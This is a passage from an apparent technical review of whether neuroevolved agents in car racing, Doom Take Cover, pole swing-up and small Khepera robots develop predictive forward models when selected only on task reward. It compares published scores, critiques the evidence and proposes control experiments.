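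Their explanation is that one picture doesn't show how fast the car is going, but even a random recurrent network retains enough of the earlier pictures to reveal it. Suppose, for example, that a memory unit tracks a moving ball, and at each frame it keeps half of its old value and adds half of the ball's current position. If the ball moves 3 places per frame, the unit settles 3 places behind it, so when the ball is at 13 the unit holds 10. A linear controller can subtract the unit's value from the ball's position to get the speed, and the position and speed together are enough to forecast where the ball will be.

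A random memory can carry predictive information, and the controller can turn it into a forecast. The control therefore shows that nobody had to train or evolve the memory to predict, but not that these drivers never predict. If evolution discovered any forecasting in the agent with the random memory, it did so in the controller's 867 parameters.

(A trained memory might still help at the very top. The re-implementation had less computing power than the original and fell short of its score, and a later reproduction of Ha and Schmidhuber's agent averaged 915.9 on a newer version of the game. Nobody seems to have repeated the random-memory comparison at that level.)

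Chang and Futagami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convolutional Reservoir Computing*, went further and left both the vision and the memory random. Their visual module turns the image into 512 features, $v_t$, through three convolutional layers and one ordinary layer, all with fixed random weights. The memory is an echo state network, a recurrent network whose random weights are scaled so that traces of past inputs fade gradually:

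$$h_{t+1} = 0.2\,h_t + 0.8\tanh(W_{\text{in}}v_t + W h_t).$$

Only a linear controller with 3,075 weights evolved. The agent scored 902 ± 21, practically the same as the original with its trained modules. Its memory doesn't receive the car's actions, and none of the memory's weights were trained. Without the memory, the random visual features gave 864 ± 79. *Convolutional Reservoir Computing for World Models* (Chang and Futagami, 2019), an earlier version of the work, reported a similar result (901 ± 20). It also reported that a single random layer with no convolutions scored above 880 on the training tracks.

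This seems to conflict with the treatment in which Risi and Stanley left vision and memory random and the car never learned to drive. Chang and Futagami note that its best training averages stayed below 200, and they credit their own success to ideas borrowed from echo state networks. The size of the random weights is probably one reason for the difference. By a rough calculation that ignores the offsets, the starting weights that Risi and Stanley describe shrink the signal about 2.4-fold at each convolutional layer, or 36-fold over four layers. Mutating the controller in steps of 0.01 would take a very long time to amplify what is left. Chang and Futagami's first layer instead enlarges the signal about threefold. They also used many more visual features and a different evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, so the size of the weights may not fully explain the difference.

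Risi and Stanley's failed treatment left two modules random, so we can't tell from it whether evolution had to shape the vision, the memory or both. Comparing the car-racing agents shows which combination would help.

| Agent | Vision | Memory | Controller | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber, full agent | trained | trained | evolved | 906 ± 21 |
| Ha and Schmidhuber, no memory | trained | none | evolved | 632 ± 251 |
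| Ha and Schmidhuber, no memory, extra layer | trained | none | evolved | 788 ± 141 |
| Re-implementation, trained memory | trained | trained | evolved | 860 ± 120 |
| Re-implementation, random memory | trained | random | evolved | 870 ± 120 |
| Risi and Stanley, whole agent | evolved | evolved | evolved | 903 ± 72 |
| Risi and Stanley, controller only | random | random | evolved | below 200 in training |
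| Chang and Futagami, full agent | random | random | evolved | 902 ± 21 |
| Chang and Futagami, no memory | random | none | evolved | 864 ± 79 |
| Missing | evolved | random | evolved | – |

The missing control is an agent with an evolved visual module, an evolved controller and a frozen random memory. The memory's weights would need to be scaled sensibly, because otherwise the agent might fail only because the signal faded. If it scored about 900, there would be no reason to think that the evolved memory had discovered anything useful, predictive or otherwise. If it scored well below that, evolution must have improved the memory, and it would be worth testing whether the improvement was prediction.

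### Dodging fireballs

In *Take Cover*, a task built on the video game Doom, the agent stands along one wall of a room while monsters at the opposite wall throw fireballs at it. It can move left, move right or stand still, and it earns a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. Random play averages 210 points, and the task counts as solved at an average of 750 over 100 games.

Ha and Schmidhuber solved this task with a method that requires a working forward model. They trained the memory to predict the next latent code and whether the agent would die, then evolved the controller entirely inside the memory's simulation of the game. In the real game, the controller survived for an average of 1,092 ± 556 steps. This worked only when they made the simulation fairly random. When they reduced the randomness almost to zero, the simulated monsters stopped shooting, and controllers survived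 for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulation but 193 in the real game, which is worse than random play. Selection favours anything that raises the score, including exploiting the model's errors.

The simple genetic algorithm that had worked for car racing failed on Take Cover. Risi and Stanley suspected that the modules were getting in each other's way. Suppose a mutation makes the visual module better at tracking fireballs. The controller has adapted to the old latent codes, so the new ones confuse it and the score drops. Selection then discards the mutant before its controller has had time to adapt. Their remedy, Deep Innovation Protection, gives each network an age as well as a score:

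1. All 200 networks start at age zero.
2. Each network plays the game, and its age goes up by one.
3. The algorithm ranks the networks on both score and age, where younger is better. One network beats another outright if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one.
4. Parents come from the better-ranked half. The algorithm draws two at random, keeps the better one and adds noise to its vision, memory or controller, with equal chances.
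5. If the noise went into the vision or the memory, the child's age returns to zero. If it went into the controller, the child keeps its age.

For example, suppose one network has age 12 and scores 600, while a mutant of age 0 scores 400. Neither beats the other outright, so the mutant has a chance to survive while its controller catches up. A network of age 5 that also scores 400 loses to the mutant, because it is older and scores no higher.

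Strictly speaking, these agents did not evolve on task reward alone. But age contains no information about whether a memory predicts well, and harmful and useful changes to the memory get the same protection.

Risi and Stanley compared five treatments, with ten runs each. One reset the age after changes to vision or memory, as above. Two others reset it after changes to the controller, or to either the memory or the controller. The fourth assigned random ages from 0 to 20, and the fifth used no age at all. Protecting changes to vision and memory did significantly better in training than the other four treatments. Random ages did better than no age, so part of the benefit probably comes from keeping the population diverse. The resulting solution averaged 824 ± 492 over 100 games. The standard error is about 49 points, so the true average is probably above the threshold of 750. In car racing,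 protection made no noticeable difference (905 ± 80 with it, 903 ± 72 without).

### Forecasting a hit, or seeing a fireball

Risi and Stanley again drew t-SNE maps, with separate maps for the latent codes and the hidden states. The latent codes did not separate by action, but the hidden states formed two clear groups, one for moving left and one for moving right. The researchers took this to show the value of the information the memory carries over time, and suggested that avoiding dead ends seems to need some forward prediction.

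We should expect some separation by action whatever the memory contains. The controller computes a single number,

$$a = w_z \cdot z + w_h \cdot h + b,$$

and the agent moves left if $a$ is below −0.3 and right if it is above 0.3. If most of the variation in $a$ comes from $h$, the hidden states for "left" and "right" must lie on opposite sides of a plane. That follows from the controller being linear. The t-SNE map does add something, because clear groups on it mean that hidden states leading to the same action also resemble one another more generally. But the memory receives the agent's previous action as an input, and an agent that moves left for twenty steps in a row will have twenty hidden states with similar recent histories.

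The maps suggest that this agent relies on its memory, since the code for the current picture alone doesn't determine what it does. They don't show what the memory contains, which could be the path of a fireball or just the direction the agent was already moving.

A second use of $\sigma_t$, the squared deviation of mean activity, gives more interesting evidence. The mere presence of fireballs did not seem to affect the memory, but its activity changed markedly when the agent stood in the path of an approaching one. Risi and Stanley show frames from two such situations, one in which the agent moved out of the way and one in which it had no time to move and got hit. They write that the memory "seems to have learned to predict if a fireball would hit".

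A unit that detects only what is on the screen now could do the same. The agent always faces the far wall, so a fireball coming straight at it appears near the middle of the view and grows. A unit that responds to a large bright patch in the middle would become active in just these frames. A fireball on a diagonal course is a little harder to detect. If it is going to hit a stationary agent, it stays at the same place on the screen while it grows, so detecting it takes a few frames of memory but, as with the outfielder, no estimate of where the fireball will be.

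In the broad sense, this activity carries predictive information, because someone who could read it could anticipate a hit. Whether it amounts to predictive dynamics depends on how it changes with the agent's actions. In Ha and Schmidhuber's pseudocode, the memory receives each action before the next picture arrives. An experimenter could therefore take one dangerous frame, feed the memory "left" or "stand still", and see whether the activity fades for "left" before a new picture shows the escape. If the activity only detected present geometry, it would not fade until the new picture arrived. Risi and Stanley did not run this test, and two illustrated situations are too few to show how often the activity and the danger occur together.

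In the run Risi and Stanley describe, the agent could at first only stand still or move right. Its score jumped around generation 34, when it began to move both ways, and again around generation 56, when its internal states began to separate clearly by action. The memory's weights approached their final values more slowly than the visual module's, which Risi and Stanley attribute to the difficulty of finding the right dynamics. However, random drift would also produce a slow approach. In a random walk, the expected distance to the end point is proportional to the square root of the number of steps left, so after half of its mutations, a module drifting without selection would still be at 71 per cent of its initial distance from its final weights.

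### Passing both tasks with very little

Later evolved agents show how little these games require. Tang and colleagues evolved one with only 3,667 weights. It cuts the screen into 529 overlapping patches, picks the ten that an attention mechanism ranks highest, and passes their positions, but not their contents, to a recurrent controller with 16 units. It scored 914 ± 15 on car racing and 1,125 ± 589 on Take Cover, beating the original world model on both. While driving, it mostly attends to the edges of the road, but it shifts to a bend before the car starts to turn. This is foresight only in a loose sense, because the camera looks down from above and the agent can see the coming bend without predicting it.

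*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) reduced the input still further. Its agent divides the picture into regions of similar colour and passes the controller the centre of one of them, so the 16-unit memory receives two numbers per frame. The agent averaged a score of 910 over 400 car-racing tracks. It chose the smaller area of grass, which usually lies in the direction the car has to turn, so a controller can drive fairly well by steering towards it.

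On Take Cover, the same design averaged 931 over 400 games while ignoring the fireballs. It watched the rightmost monster and moved from side to side in a steady rhythm. This works because the monsters aim at where the agent is now, so an agent that keeps moving is usually somewhere else when the fireball arrives. Pinto and Tavares also retrained the patch-based agent on a smaller computing budget. That agent attended to fireballs and walls, but its average of 959 was statistically indistinguishable from 931. They suspect that its controller may also have relied mainly on the side-to-side rhythm.

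This matters for Risi and Stanley's agent, whose score of 824 is lower than that of an agent that doesn't look at fireballs. If the agent moved in a rhythm, its memory would have to track which way it was going, which would also explain why its next action can be predicted from its hidden state but not from the picture. But a rhythm can't be the whole explanation. When Risi and Stanley disturbed small parts of the image, the fireballs and walls were among the parts that changed the agent's output. The agent does respond to fireballs, but it didn't need to forecast them to pass 750.

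It may not have needed a memory either. Chang and Futagami's random visual features averaged 832 ± 483 on Take Cover without a memory and 922 ± 450 with the random memory added. Over 100 games each, that difference could easily be chance.

A designer can also supply the recent past directly. In *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution*, Garbus and Pollack (2025) evolved car-racing networks that receive the last four frames together. They tested whether searching over a compressed description of the weights works as well as searching the weights themselves, and over fifteen runs it did. Because four frames already contain the car's speed, an agent like this can respond to motion without evolving a memory for it.

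Take Cover does reward more than a steady rhythm. When Pinto and Tavares gave the controller ten regions instead of one and made some other enlargements, the average score rose to 1,193 and the agent seemed to react more to fireballs. Prediction might begin to help at that level, although quick reactions might be enough. In both games, the agent gets a new image at every step that usually already shows the next bend or fireball, so it has little need to rely on a forecast.

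## Agents shown only a fraction of their observations

Freeman and colleagues hid most of the agent's observations to make forecasts more useful to it. Under *observational dropout*, the agent sees its real surroundings only occasionally and otherwise acts on the output of a second network, the model. They selected both networks only for their score on the task. In one of their three experiments, the model came to imitate the real physics well enough for a new agent to train in it. But hiding observations doesn't always produce an accurate model. In an earlier racing experiment with failing sensors, evolution produced prediction networks that greatly improved the driving even though their predictions were very inaccurate.

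### How observational dropout works

The policy $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, chooses the actions. The model $M$, with weights $\phi$, fills the gaps. Write $s_t$ for the true state and $\hat s_t$ for what the policy receives. At each step:

1. The policy chooses an action from what it has received, $a_t = \pi(\hat s_t;\theta)$.
2. The real environment moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and the agent earns its reward for that move.
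3. With probability $p$, the *peek probability*, the policy next receives the real state. Otherwise it receives the model's output.

The full state of this altered environment is a pair, the true state and the one the policy receives, and it changes by the rule

$$(s_t,\hat s_t)\;\to\;\begin{cases}(s_{t+1},\; s_{t+1}) & \text{with probability } p\\ (s_{t+1},\; M(\hat s_t,a_t;\phi)) & \text{with probability } 1-p.\end{cases}$$

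(The equation in the paper has its inequality the wrong way round, which would make $p$ the chance of *not* seeing. The text and the results treat it as the chance of seeing.)

The policy gets no signal indicating whether its input is a real observation or the model's output. During a blind stretch, the model takes its own last output as input, so its errors accumulate until the next real observation removes them. At $p=10\%$, the wait for a real observation averages ten steps, and about one wait in eight lasts more than twenty.

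The reward depends only on the true states and the actions. The algorithm never compares $\hat s_t$ with $s_t$, so a model with nonsensical outputs would not lower the reward if the policy still performed well with them.

Freeman and colleagues train their models with population-based REINFORCE, which is much closer to an evolution strategy than to ordinary gradient training, although they describe the models as trained with policy gradients. REINFORCE is a reinforcement-learning method that makes random choices and then makes the ones that preceded high rewards more likely. Usually the choices are the agent's actions, and the method has to differentiate through the network to make an action more likely. In the population-based version, each choice is a complete list of weights. OpenAI's *evolution strategies* explains that an evolution strategy makes the same kind of choice.

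If the algorithm draws the weights as $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ Gaussian, the gradient of the log-probability of that draw with respect to the centre $\mu$ is $\epsilon/\sigma$. REINFORCE multiplies this gradient by the score and averages over the candidates, which gives the evolution-strategy update that Salimans and colleagues used, apart from the step size. Implementations differ in whether they subtract an average score or adjust $\sigma$ during the search, but they all use only the total reward at the end of a trial and never differentiate through either network, so the experiments count as evolutionary search. Ha's blog post *evolving stable strategies* (2017) describes the same reliance on total reward in evolution strategies generally.

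### Swinging up a pole

The main experiment uses a harder version of the cart-and-pole task, in which the cart has to swing the pole up and then keep it there. No linear controller can do this, because the cart must first add energy and then remove it. The policy has only 10 hidden units and 71 parameters. Each run tested 384 candidates per generation, with 16 trials each, for 10,000 generations, or about 61 million trials in total.

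A score above roughly 500 means the agent swings the pole up and balances it most of the time. Agents still managed this at $p=10\%$, and at $p=5\%$ they solved the task about half the time.

A good score under dropout doesn't show that the model predicts. Its output might be a code that only this policy can use, or a replay of a typical successful swing, regardless of what the cart does. To rule out both, Freeman and colleagues discarded the policy, trained a new one from scratch entirely inside the model, and then tested it on the real cart. A policy trained on such a code would fail when given real observations, and one trained inside a replay would learn nothing because its actions would have no effect.

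Some of the new policies worked. At high $p$ the agent could do without the model, and no useful one formed. The best models came from runs with $p$ at about 3 to 5 per cent, where the agents themselves were starting to fail at the task. These models are the report's clearest case so far of predictive dynamics that arose from selection on task reward, because a new policy could learn from them only if they responded to its actions roughly as the real cart would.

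Freeman and colleagues also trained models explicitly, by the usual method of minimising the error in the next observation, on recordings of another agent learning the task. Their published figures give these scores for policies moved from the model to the real cart:

| Model in which the policy practised | Score on the real cart |
|---|---|
| Trained to predict, 120 hidden units | 274 ± 122 |
| Trained to predict, 1,200 hidden units | 430 ± 15 |
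| Best model from observational dropout, 120 hidden units | 593 ± 24 |

According to the paper, the advantage of the dropout models "goes away" when the explicit model is ten times wider. This presumably refers to typical dropout models, because the best one's score of 593 is still well above the wider explicit model's 430. The 593 also overstates how well dropout models usually do, since it is the best result from as many as 120 runs, ten at each of twelve peek probabilities. The size of the winning model isn't entirely clear either, since the appendix gives the model 30 hidden units. A small model selected for usefulness can probably beat an equally small one trained for accuracy, but the model trained for accuracy probably catches up when it has enough capacity. A small network trained for accuracy has to spread its capacity over everything in the recordings, whether or not it matters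 for the task.

The models were wrong in a consistent way. In one of them the pole came to rest at a tilt, and a policy trained there swung the real pole up but balanced it only for a while before it fell. Freeman and colleagues report that even the most successful transferred policies typically behaved this way, which seems slightly at odds with a top score of 593. They argue that balancing requires little from the model, because an occasional observation of the real pole is enough to correct the policy, whereas swinging the pole up is hard and the policy relies on the model to do it. Selection therefore fitted the model to the swing and left its upright angle slightly off. A policy trained inside the model gets no observations of the real pole to correct it, so it learns to balance at the wrong angle.

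### Apples and fires

In the second experiment, an agent walks around a 12-by-12 grid with 30 apples, which increase its reward, and 30 fires, which reduce it. The agent sees only a 5-by-5 window around itself. Neither network has any memory, so if the agent moves right, for example, the ideal model shifts everything in the window one cell to the left and has to guess the new column on the right.

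Freeman and colleagues compared two designs. The fully connected model has 10,650 parameters and computes every cell at once from the whole window and the action. The convolutional model has only 1,201 parameters because it applies one small network to each cell in turn, using that cell, its four neighbours and the action as input. It can learn a rule such as "after a move to the right, copy the right-hand neighbour" once and use it everywhere, while the fully connected model has to learn the rule separately for each cell.

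Agents with the convolutional model scored higher than those with the fully connected model, although one of the paper's reviewers saw no significant difference. The models differed more clearly in what they had learned. For each direction, Freeman and colleagues took 1,000 random moves and correlated the model's output with what the agent would have seen next. A typical convolutional model, from a run at $p=75\%$, had learned reliable transitions for moves down and right, but not for moves up or left. The fully connected models produced maps that nobody could interpret, but their agents still scored almost as high.

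The model may be missing two directions because the agent relies on it mainly when moving down or right, so selection would do little to improve its predictions for up and left. Counting the agent's blind moves in each direction would test this explanation. The designer also contributed much to the convolutional model by choosing an architecture in which even a perfect shift is a simple rule. Random variation is far more likely to produce that rule there than among 10,650 independent weights.

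### Driving with most of the frames removed

For car racing, Freeman and colleagues used a visual module that gradient descent had already trained to compress and reconstruct images, so they did not have to evolve image processing. The policy gets a latent code of 16 numbers. The model has 10 hidden units. It takes the latest code and the action and outputs a *change* in the code, $\Delta z = M(z,a)$.

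The agent could still drive round the track, with occasional mistakes, when it saw only 30 per cent of the frames. To see what the model produced in place of the missing frames, the researchers turned its output into images with the visual module's decoder. In the two drives they show, the model shifted the car slightly relative to the road, as the steering would, and predicted some bends correctly. After a long stretch without observations, it also predicted a bend that wasn't there. Its predictions mostly left out the car's forward motion unless a bend was in view.

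These pictures suggest a rough forward model, but the driving score is weaker evidence for one than it seems. At $p=30\%$ there are on average only 2.3 blind frames between real ones, and fewer than 3 per cent of gaps last ten frames or more. Because the model outputs a change, a model that always output zero would hold the last image still, and the agent may well be able to drive that way for two or three frames. An agent that kept seeing the last real image until the next one arrived would have been a useful baseline.

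In the second test, Freeman and colleagues froze the model, discarded the policy, and trained a new linear policy that received only the model's 10 hidden units. The average score was highest for models evolved at $p$ around 40 per cent, and the best single policy scored 873 ± 71. Models evolved at high $p$ serve as a rough control, since the agent hardly needed them, and their hidden units were less useful. Selection under dropout therefore improved the features, but they weren't necessarily forecasts, because a linear policy would also benefit from units that described the *current* bend in a convenient form.

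The paper plots this result against the scores of Ha and Schmidhuber (906) and Risi and Stanley (903) and labels both as models learned through a prediction loss, but Risi and Stanley's agent had no such loss. Unlike the pole experiment, this one therefore has no explicitly trained model of the same size for comparison.

### Whether the model is just a memory

The reviewers of Freeman and colleagues' paper liked its idea but doubted how much it had established. One argued that if the policy is expressive enough to tell real observations from generated ones, the "model" need not predict anything. It could carry any useful information about the past, the policy could learn to decode it, and the two together would be an ordinary recurrent network.

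Suppose the cart's real position always lies between −2 and 2. A model could output 7 to signal that the pole was moving fast when last seen. A policy with enough hidden units could treat numbers above 2 as messages and everything else as positions. The agent might score very well even though its model would be useless as a description of the cart.

Freeman and colleagues accept this but say they usually kept the policy too small for it to happen. That is a reasonable defence for the pole and racing tasks, where the policies have 71 and 203 adjustable numbers. It doesn't hold for the grid world, where the policy has hidden layers of 100 and 32 units and about 8,500 adjustable numbers. They themselves cite the uninterpretable fully connected models there as a counterexample. The convolutional model partly predicted even with this large policy, presumably because its architecture left little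 room for a code. So the designer has to restrict either the policy that reads the model or the model itself.

Using a small policy makes it less likely that the model and policy share a private code, but does not rule it out. The transfer test is better evidence against such a code, but only the pole experiment included one.

Another reviewer asked whether a learned model would help with new tasks. One attraction of a world model is that it should remain useful when the goal changes, so a model learned by driving forwards round a track should help with driving backwards. Freeman and colleagues did not test this, and replied that it would depend on whether the new task used the same dynamics as the old one. The grid world results suggest that the reviewer was right to worry, because a model that had learned only about moving down and right would be little help if the apples were all up and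 to the left. The new policies in the pole experiment had the same goal as the old ones, so they test whether the model depends on its original policy, not on its original task.

After the explicit baselines were added, the remaining objection was that nobody had shown why one would want to learn a model this way. That seems a fair objection to using the method in engineering, given the 61 million trials. It is a weaker objection to using the experiments as evidence about evolution, because evolution had no prediction loss.

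### Evolved predictors that did not predict

Twelve years earlier, Marques, Togelius and colleagues had tried something very similar in *Sensorless but not Senseless* (2007). They started with a controller that had evolved to drive a simulated car using six wall sensors, a speed reading and a sensor for the next waypoint. With all its sensors working, it completed 2.84 laps in the allotted time. They then made the sensors fail and replaced the missing readings with the output of a predictor network.

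Togelius (2007), in *Optimization, Imitation and Innovation*, describes the two tasks. In the first, the sensors had a 20 per cent chance of turning off at each step and stayed off for up to 10 or 20 steps, so the car had no readings for roughly half or two thirds of the drive, respectively. In the second, every reading arrived several steps late, and the predictor had to estimate the present by predicting forward from the old reading.

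The predictors came from three methods: gradient training on recorded drives, evolution with low prediction error as the fitness, and evolution with progress round the track as the fitness. Most configurations were repeated fifty times. Predictors evolved for driving did far better on the track than the other two kinds, but their prediction errors were much higher. Across all predictors, larger errors went with better driving. In the delay task, most of the accurate predictors made the car turn left and crash, and for short delays the car did better with no predictor at all.

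Togelius attributes this partly to the information available. One set of wall distances and one action don't determine the next sensor readings, which also depend on the shape of the track ahead. Even the best-trained predictors weren't accurate enough to use for driving. The predictors evolved for driving became extensions of the controller and gave it whatever readings produced good behaviour. For example, some readings made the car hit walls back end first, so that it could keep going afterwards. One of these predictors worked with delays of 20 steps, but the researchers couldn't fully explain how the best ones worked.

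These predictors worked on other tracks but not with other controllers. In *Sensorless but not senseless*, a blog post about the paper, Togelius (2007) takes this as another sign that they weren't really predicting. Accurate sensor forecasts should help any competent controller, so the failure to transfer suggests that the predictors exploited a particular controller's habits. Freeman and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that agents can learn "goal-directed internal models" when sensory information is late or missing. That description is generous, because the predictors' output bore little relation to what the sensors would have read.

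The pole and racing set-ups share the same basic design but gave opposite results when a different controller used the model. The tests weren't identical, because the new pole policies learned inside the model, whereas the other racing controllers had no chance to adapt to the predictor. Two differences between the set-ups probably matter. The pole's observations include everything needed to compute the next one, so a good forward model was possible. The pole policy also evolved together with the model, on a mixture of real and generated observations, while the racing controller and its weaknesses were fixed, so only the predictor could adapt.

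### Does hiding observations amount to asking for prediction?

Observational dropout does not explicitly reward accurate predictions, but it makes them more useful. An agent that sees one frame in twenty must still act between those frames, so it benefits from inferring the present from what it saw earlier. Lowering $p$, the probability that the agent sees a given frame, moves the task from one where prediction helps towards one where it is necessary.

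Evolution need not produce an accurate predictive model. The racing predictors show that an agent can cope with missing observations by changing how it behaves, and no theorem rules this out for pole balancing. Even when a policy relies on a model, selection favours accuracy only where errors change the agent's actions in ways that lower its score. If the policy pushes right whenever the pole leans right, a model that predicts a lean of 10 degrees works as well as one that predicts the true 3, until the error grows large enough to change a later push.

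The design also gives a strong hint. The model receives a state and an action, as a forward model does. Its output has the same format as an observation and goes into the slot where the policy expects one, and the policy has to act well on both kinds of input. A good forward model is the most obvious thing that fits. Evolution had to find the contents of the mapping, but it didn't have to invent the idea of a separate predictor. (Other researchers have put similar gaps into the senses of evolved robots, as Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005), in *Internal simulation of perception*, did.)

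The pole experiment is good evidence that selection on task reward can build a forward model when the agent badly needs one and its architecture has a component that can serve as one. Its results at high $p$ are evidence against expecting a forward model when those conditions don't hold. At $p=90\%$, the model's output reaches the policy at one step in ten, usually for a single step at a time, and a bad forecast hardly affects the score. The model that evolved in this setting was useless, although an accurate one would have done no harm.

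### Later work

Freeman and colleagues listed three open problems: how to define a minimal world model, how to choose $p$, and the difficulty of discrete environments. Later researchers have instead mostly used missing observations to improve models that they also train to predict. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) uses "observation dropout" in a driving model, which works from its own predicted state a quarter of the time during training. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) hides random parts of the input to prepare a model for broken sensors, and reports steadier learning with similar or slightly better final scores.

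Work that trains models to predict can't show whether prediction arises without such training. Most work on so-called implicit world models can't show this either. *HarmonyDream* (2023), for instance, uses "implicit" for methods that learn only to predict future rewards, which is still a prediction loss. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies world models by what they are trained to predict, such as observations, latent states, rewards or values. That scheme has no category for the models that come from observational dropout, because they aren't trained to predict anything.

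The finding that a more accurate model is not always more useful has held up better. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) trained policies inside a learned simulator of a racing game and randomly switched off parts of the simulator as it ran. This made the simulator less accurate, but policies trained without this disruption did relatively poorly in the real game.

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) includes a control that the experiments on evolved agents lack. The study rewarded language-model agents for predicting their next observation, and the control replaced the correct targets with observations from elsewhere in the same environment. Prediction accuracy was 15 to 62 per cent lower than with the correct targets, but the agents kept a substantial part of their improvement on the tasks. Even random rewards widened the range of tasks that an agent could solve at least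 once in 64 attempts. Part of the benefit came from side effects of training, such as trying more varied actions and getting stuck in fewer loops.

A similar swap would be easy with observational dropout. An experimenter could keep an evolved racing policy but replace its model with one that repeats the last observed frame, or with one from a different run. If the score barely changed, the agent did not depend on its own model's forecasts.

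## Small evolved robots whose networks can be analysed

Swapping an agent's model for another can show whether the agent depends on it, but not how. Ten neurons have at most a hundred connections between them, so in a network that small an experimenter can find out how by following a signal from the sensors to the wheels and identifying the neuron that starts a turn. But the tasks have to be simple too, such as following a corridor, approaching a lamp or catching a falling block. If a robot manages such a task without predicting anything, the task may have been too easy to require prediction.

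What evolved in these experiments depended heavily on what the robot could do instead of predicting. Robots that temporarily lost their sensors evolved internal substitutes for the missing readings, though these looked little like the actual readings. Robots that kept their sensors tended to solve their problem by moving differently.

### Driving blindfolded

Ziemke and colleagues ran two sets of experiments in which they evolved controllers for a simulated Khepera, a two-wheeled robot about 55 millimetres across, and they rewarded prediction only in the first set.

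In that first set, a recurrent network received readings from eight short-range proximity sensors, controlled the wheels and predicted the next readings. The fitness function rewarded both safe driving along corridors and accurate prediction. Afterwards the researchers blindfolded the robot for ten steps at a time, replacing the sensor readings with the network's own predictions. The robot mostly drove badly. In the example they show, it twice failed to start a turn in time and once turned the wrong way.

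Rewarding accuracy directly produced predictions that were accurate on average but useless for steering. The sensors could detect a wall only from about one robot's width away, so the front ones were seldom active, and predicting that they would stay as they were was nearly always right. Suppose a front sensor changes at 5 steps in every 100. A network that always predicts "no change" is right 95 per cent of the time, but wrong when the robot has to turn.

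For the second set, Ziemke and colleagues dropped accuracy from the fitness function. They put the robot in a circuit of four equal corridors, with a rod standing beyond the end of each. A new sensor with ten elements could detect the rods from about 30 centimetres away, but not the walls. They first evolved a small controller, with five hidden units and no memory, that drove on real readings. Its fitness at each step was

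$$f = v_l + v_r - |v_l - v_r|,$$

where $v_l$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the two wheels, with 1 for full speed forward, 0.5 for standing still and 0 for full speed backward. This is just twice the smaller of the two values, so the robot did best by driving fast and straight and turning no more than it had to.

They then evolved a separate prediction module, which took the current sensor readings and the wheel commands and produced the next readings. The robot drove blindfolded, using the module's output in place of real readings, and they selected modules using the same $f$. Some robots drove a full lap of the circuit blind, covering more than 100 steps and four well-timed turns, on a path almost the same as the sighted one.

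The blindfolded robots drove on the output of a prediction module, and Ziemke and colleagues found no module whose output resembled the true sensor values. The controller was small enough for them to see why. With real readings, one hidden unit, h2, mainly controls the robot. It pushes the right wheel forward while the robot sees a rod. Near the end of a corridor, the robot has veered so far that it loses sight of the rod, h2 switches off, and the robot turns right for five steps. In the blindfolded robot, h2 stays fully active throughout, and two other hidden units produce a four-step turn by holding back the right wheel.

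Accurate predictions would have made the blind drive fail. During a turn, the robot sees no rod for several steps, and the real readings stay at the same low level. Neither module has a memory, so if the prediction module had reproduced those readings accurately, each module would have received the same input and given the same output at every step, and the robot would have kept turning forever. To stop in time, the robot has to count its steps, and it can only keep that count in the invented readings. Several of these did change gradually where the real ones jump.

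The result has limits. Many of the blind drives eventually ended in a collision. Other controllers drove their robots straight at the rod and then turned sharply, and no prediction module evolved that could replace those robots' sensors. Evolving the controller and the prediction module together also failed, which surprised the researchers, who had expected it to favour behaviour that was easier to predict.

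Ziemke and colleagues suggest that, in a narrow sense, their robot may not simulate perception. Marques, Togelius and colleagues evolved predictors around a fixed racing controller, and these also improved the driving with readings unlike the real ones. A counter tuned to one circuit would be enough to explain the behaviour of Ziemke's robot. One way to check is to change a single wheel command on its way into the prediction module and see whether the invented readings shift as the real ones would.

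### Anticipating only what the next action depends on

Gigliotta, Pezzulo and Nolfi (2011), in *Evolution of a predictive internal model in an embodied and situated agent*, evolved simulated robots to produce a periodic behaviour that depended on the context. Selection was for the behaviour, but the robots evolved an internal model and relied on it during periods when sensory stimulation was unavailable. As with observational dropout, these gaps made anticipation useful without rewarding its accuracy.

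The researchers analysed some of the best robots and found that the internal model anticipated functional properties of the next sensory state rather than the exact values the sensors would have given. The robots still behaved very similarly with and without their senses, and they moved smoothly from one phase to the other.

It is easy to see how both can be true. Write $\pi(s)$ for the action that a controller takes on reading $s$. For blind driving to look like sighted driving, the invented reading $\hat s_t$ doesn't have to equal the real one. It is enough that

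$$\pi(\hat s_t) = \pi(s_t)$$

at every step. Take a robot that turns right when its left sensor reads above 0.5 and otherwise goes straight. Suppose that the true readings over four steps would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, so that it goes straight twice and then turns twice. One internal model produces 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. Its average error is 0.175, and the robot does exactly the right thing. Another model produces 0.1, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.9. Its average error is only about a third as large, but the robot turns a step late and may hit the wall. Selection on behaviour favours the first model, and selection on average accuracy favours the second.

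A model of this kind is still a forecast in the ordinary sense, because it has the value "something on the left" ready at the step where the sensor would have reported it. But it works with only one controller. If we moved the robot's turning point from 0.5 to 0.65, this model would stop working, as the racing predictors did with other controllers, while a model that predicted the true readings would keep working.

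Ziemke's robot shows that the invented readings may also need to contain more information than the real ones. The condition above specifies what the robot must do at each step, but not how it can distinguish the fourth step of a turn from the third when the real readings are the same. If the network has no memory in which to count the steps, the invented readings must include the count.

The strength of Gigliotta and colleagues' finding as evidence of prediction depends on how regular the robots' behaviour was. If a robot repeats the same movements, an internal rhythm with the right period will produce the right value at the right time, regardless of what the robot actually does. The dependence on context rules out a single fixed rhythm, but not a small set of them. The analysis also covers only some of the best robots, so it shows that such a model can evolve but not how often it does. Gigliotta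 and colleagues suggest from this finding that internal models may have arisen because they helped behaviour directly, and only later taken on other cognitive functions.

### Moving so that there is nothing to predict

People find it hard to tickle themselves. The classical explanation is that the brain uses a forward model, which predicts the sensation a movement will cause from a copy of the motor command, and then subtracts that prediction from the sensory input. *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli* (Garner and Egbert, 2022) tests an evolved robot on a problem that this mechanism should solve.

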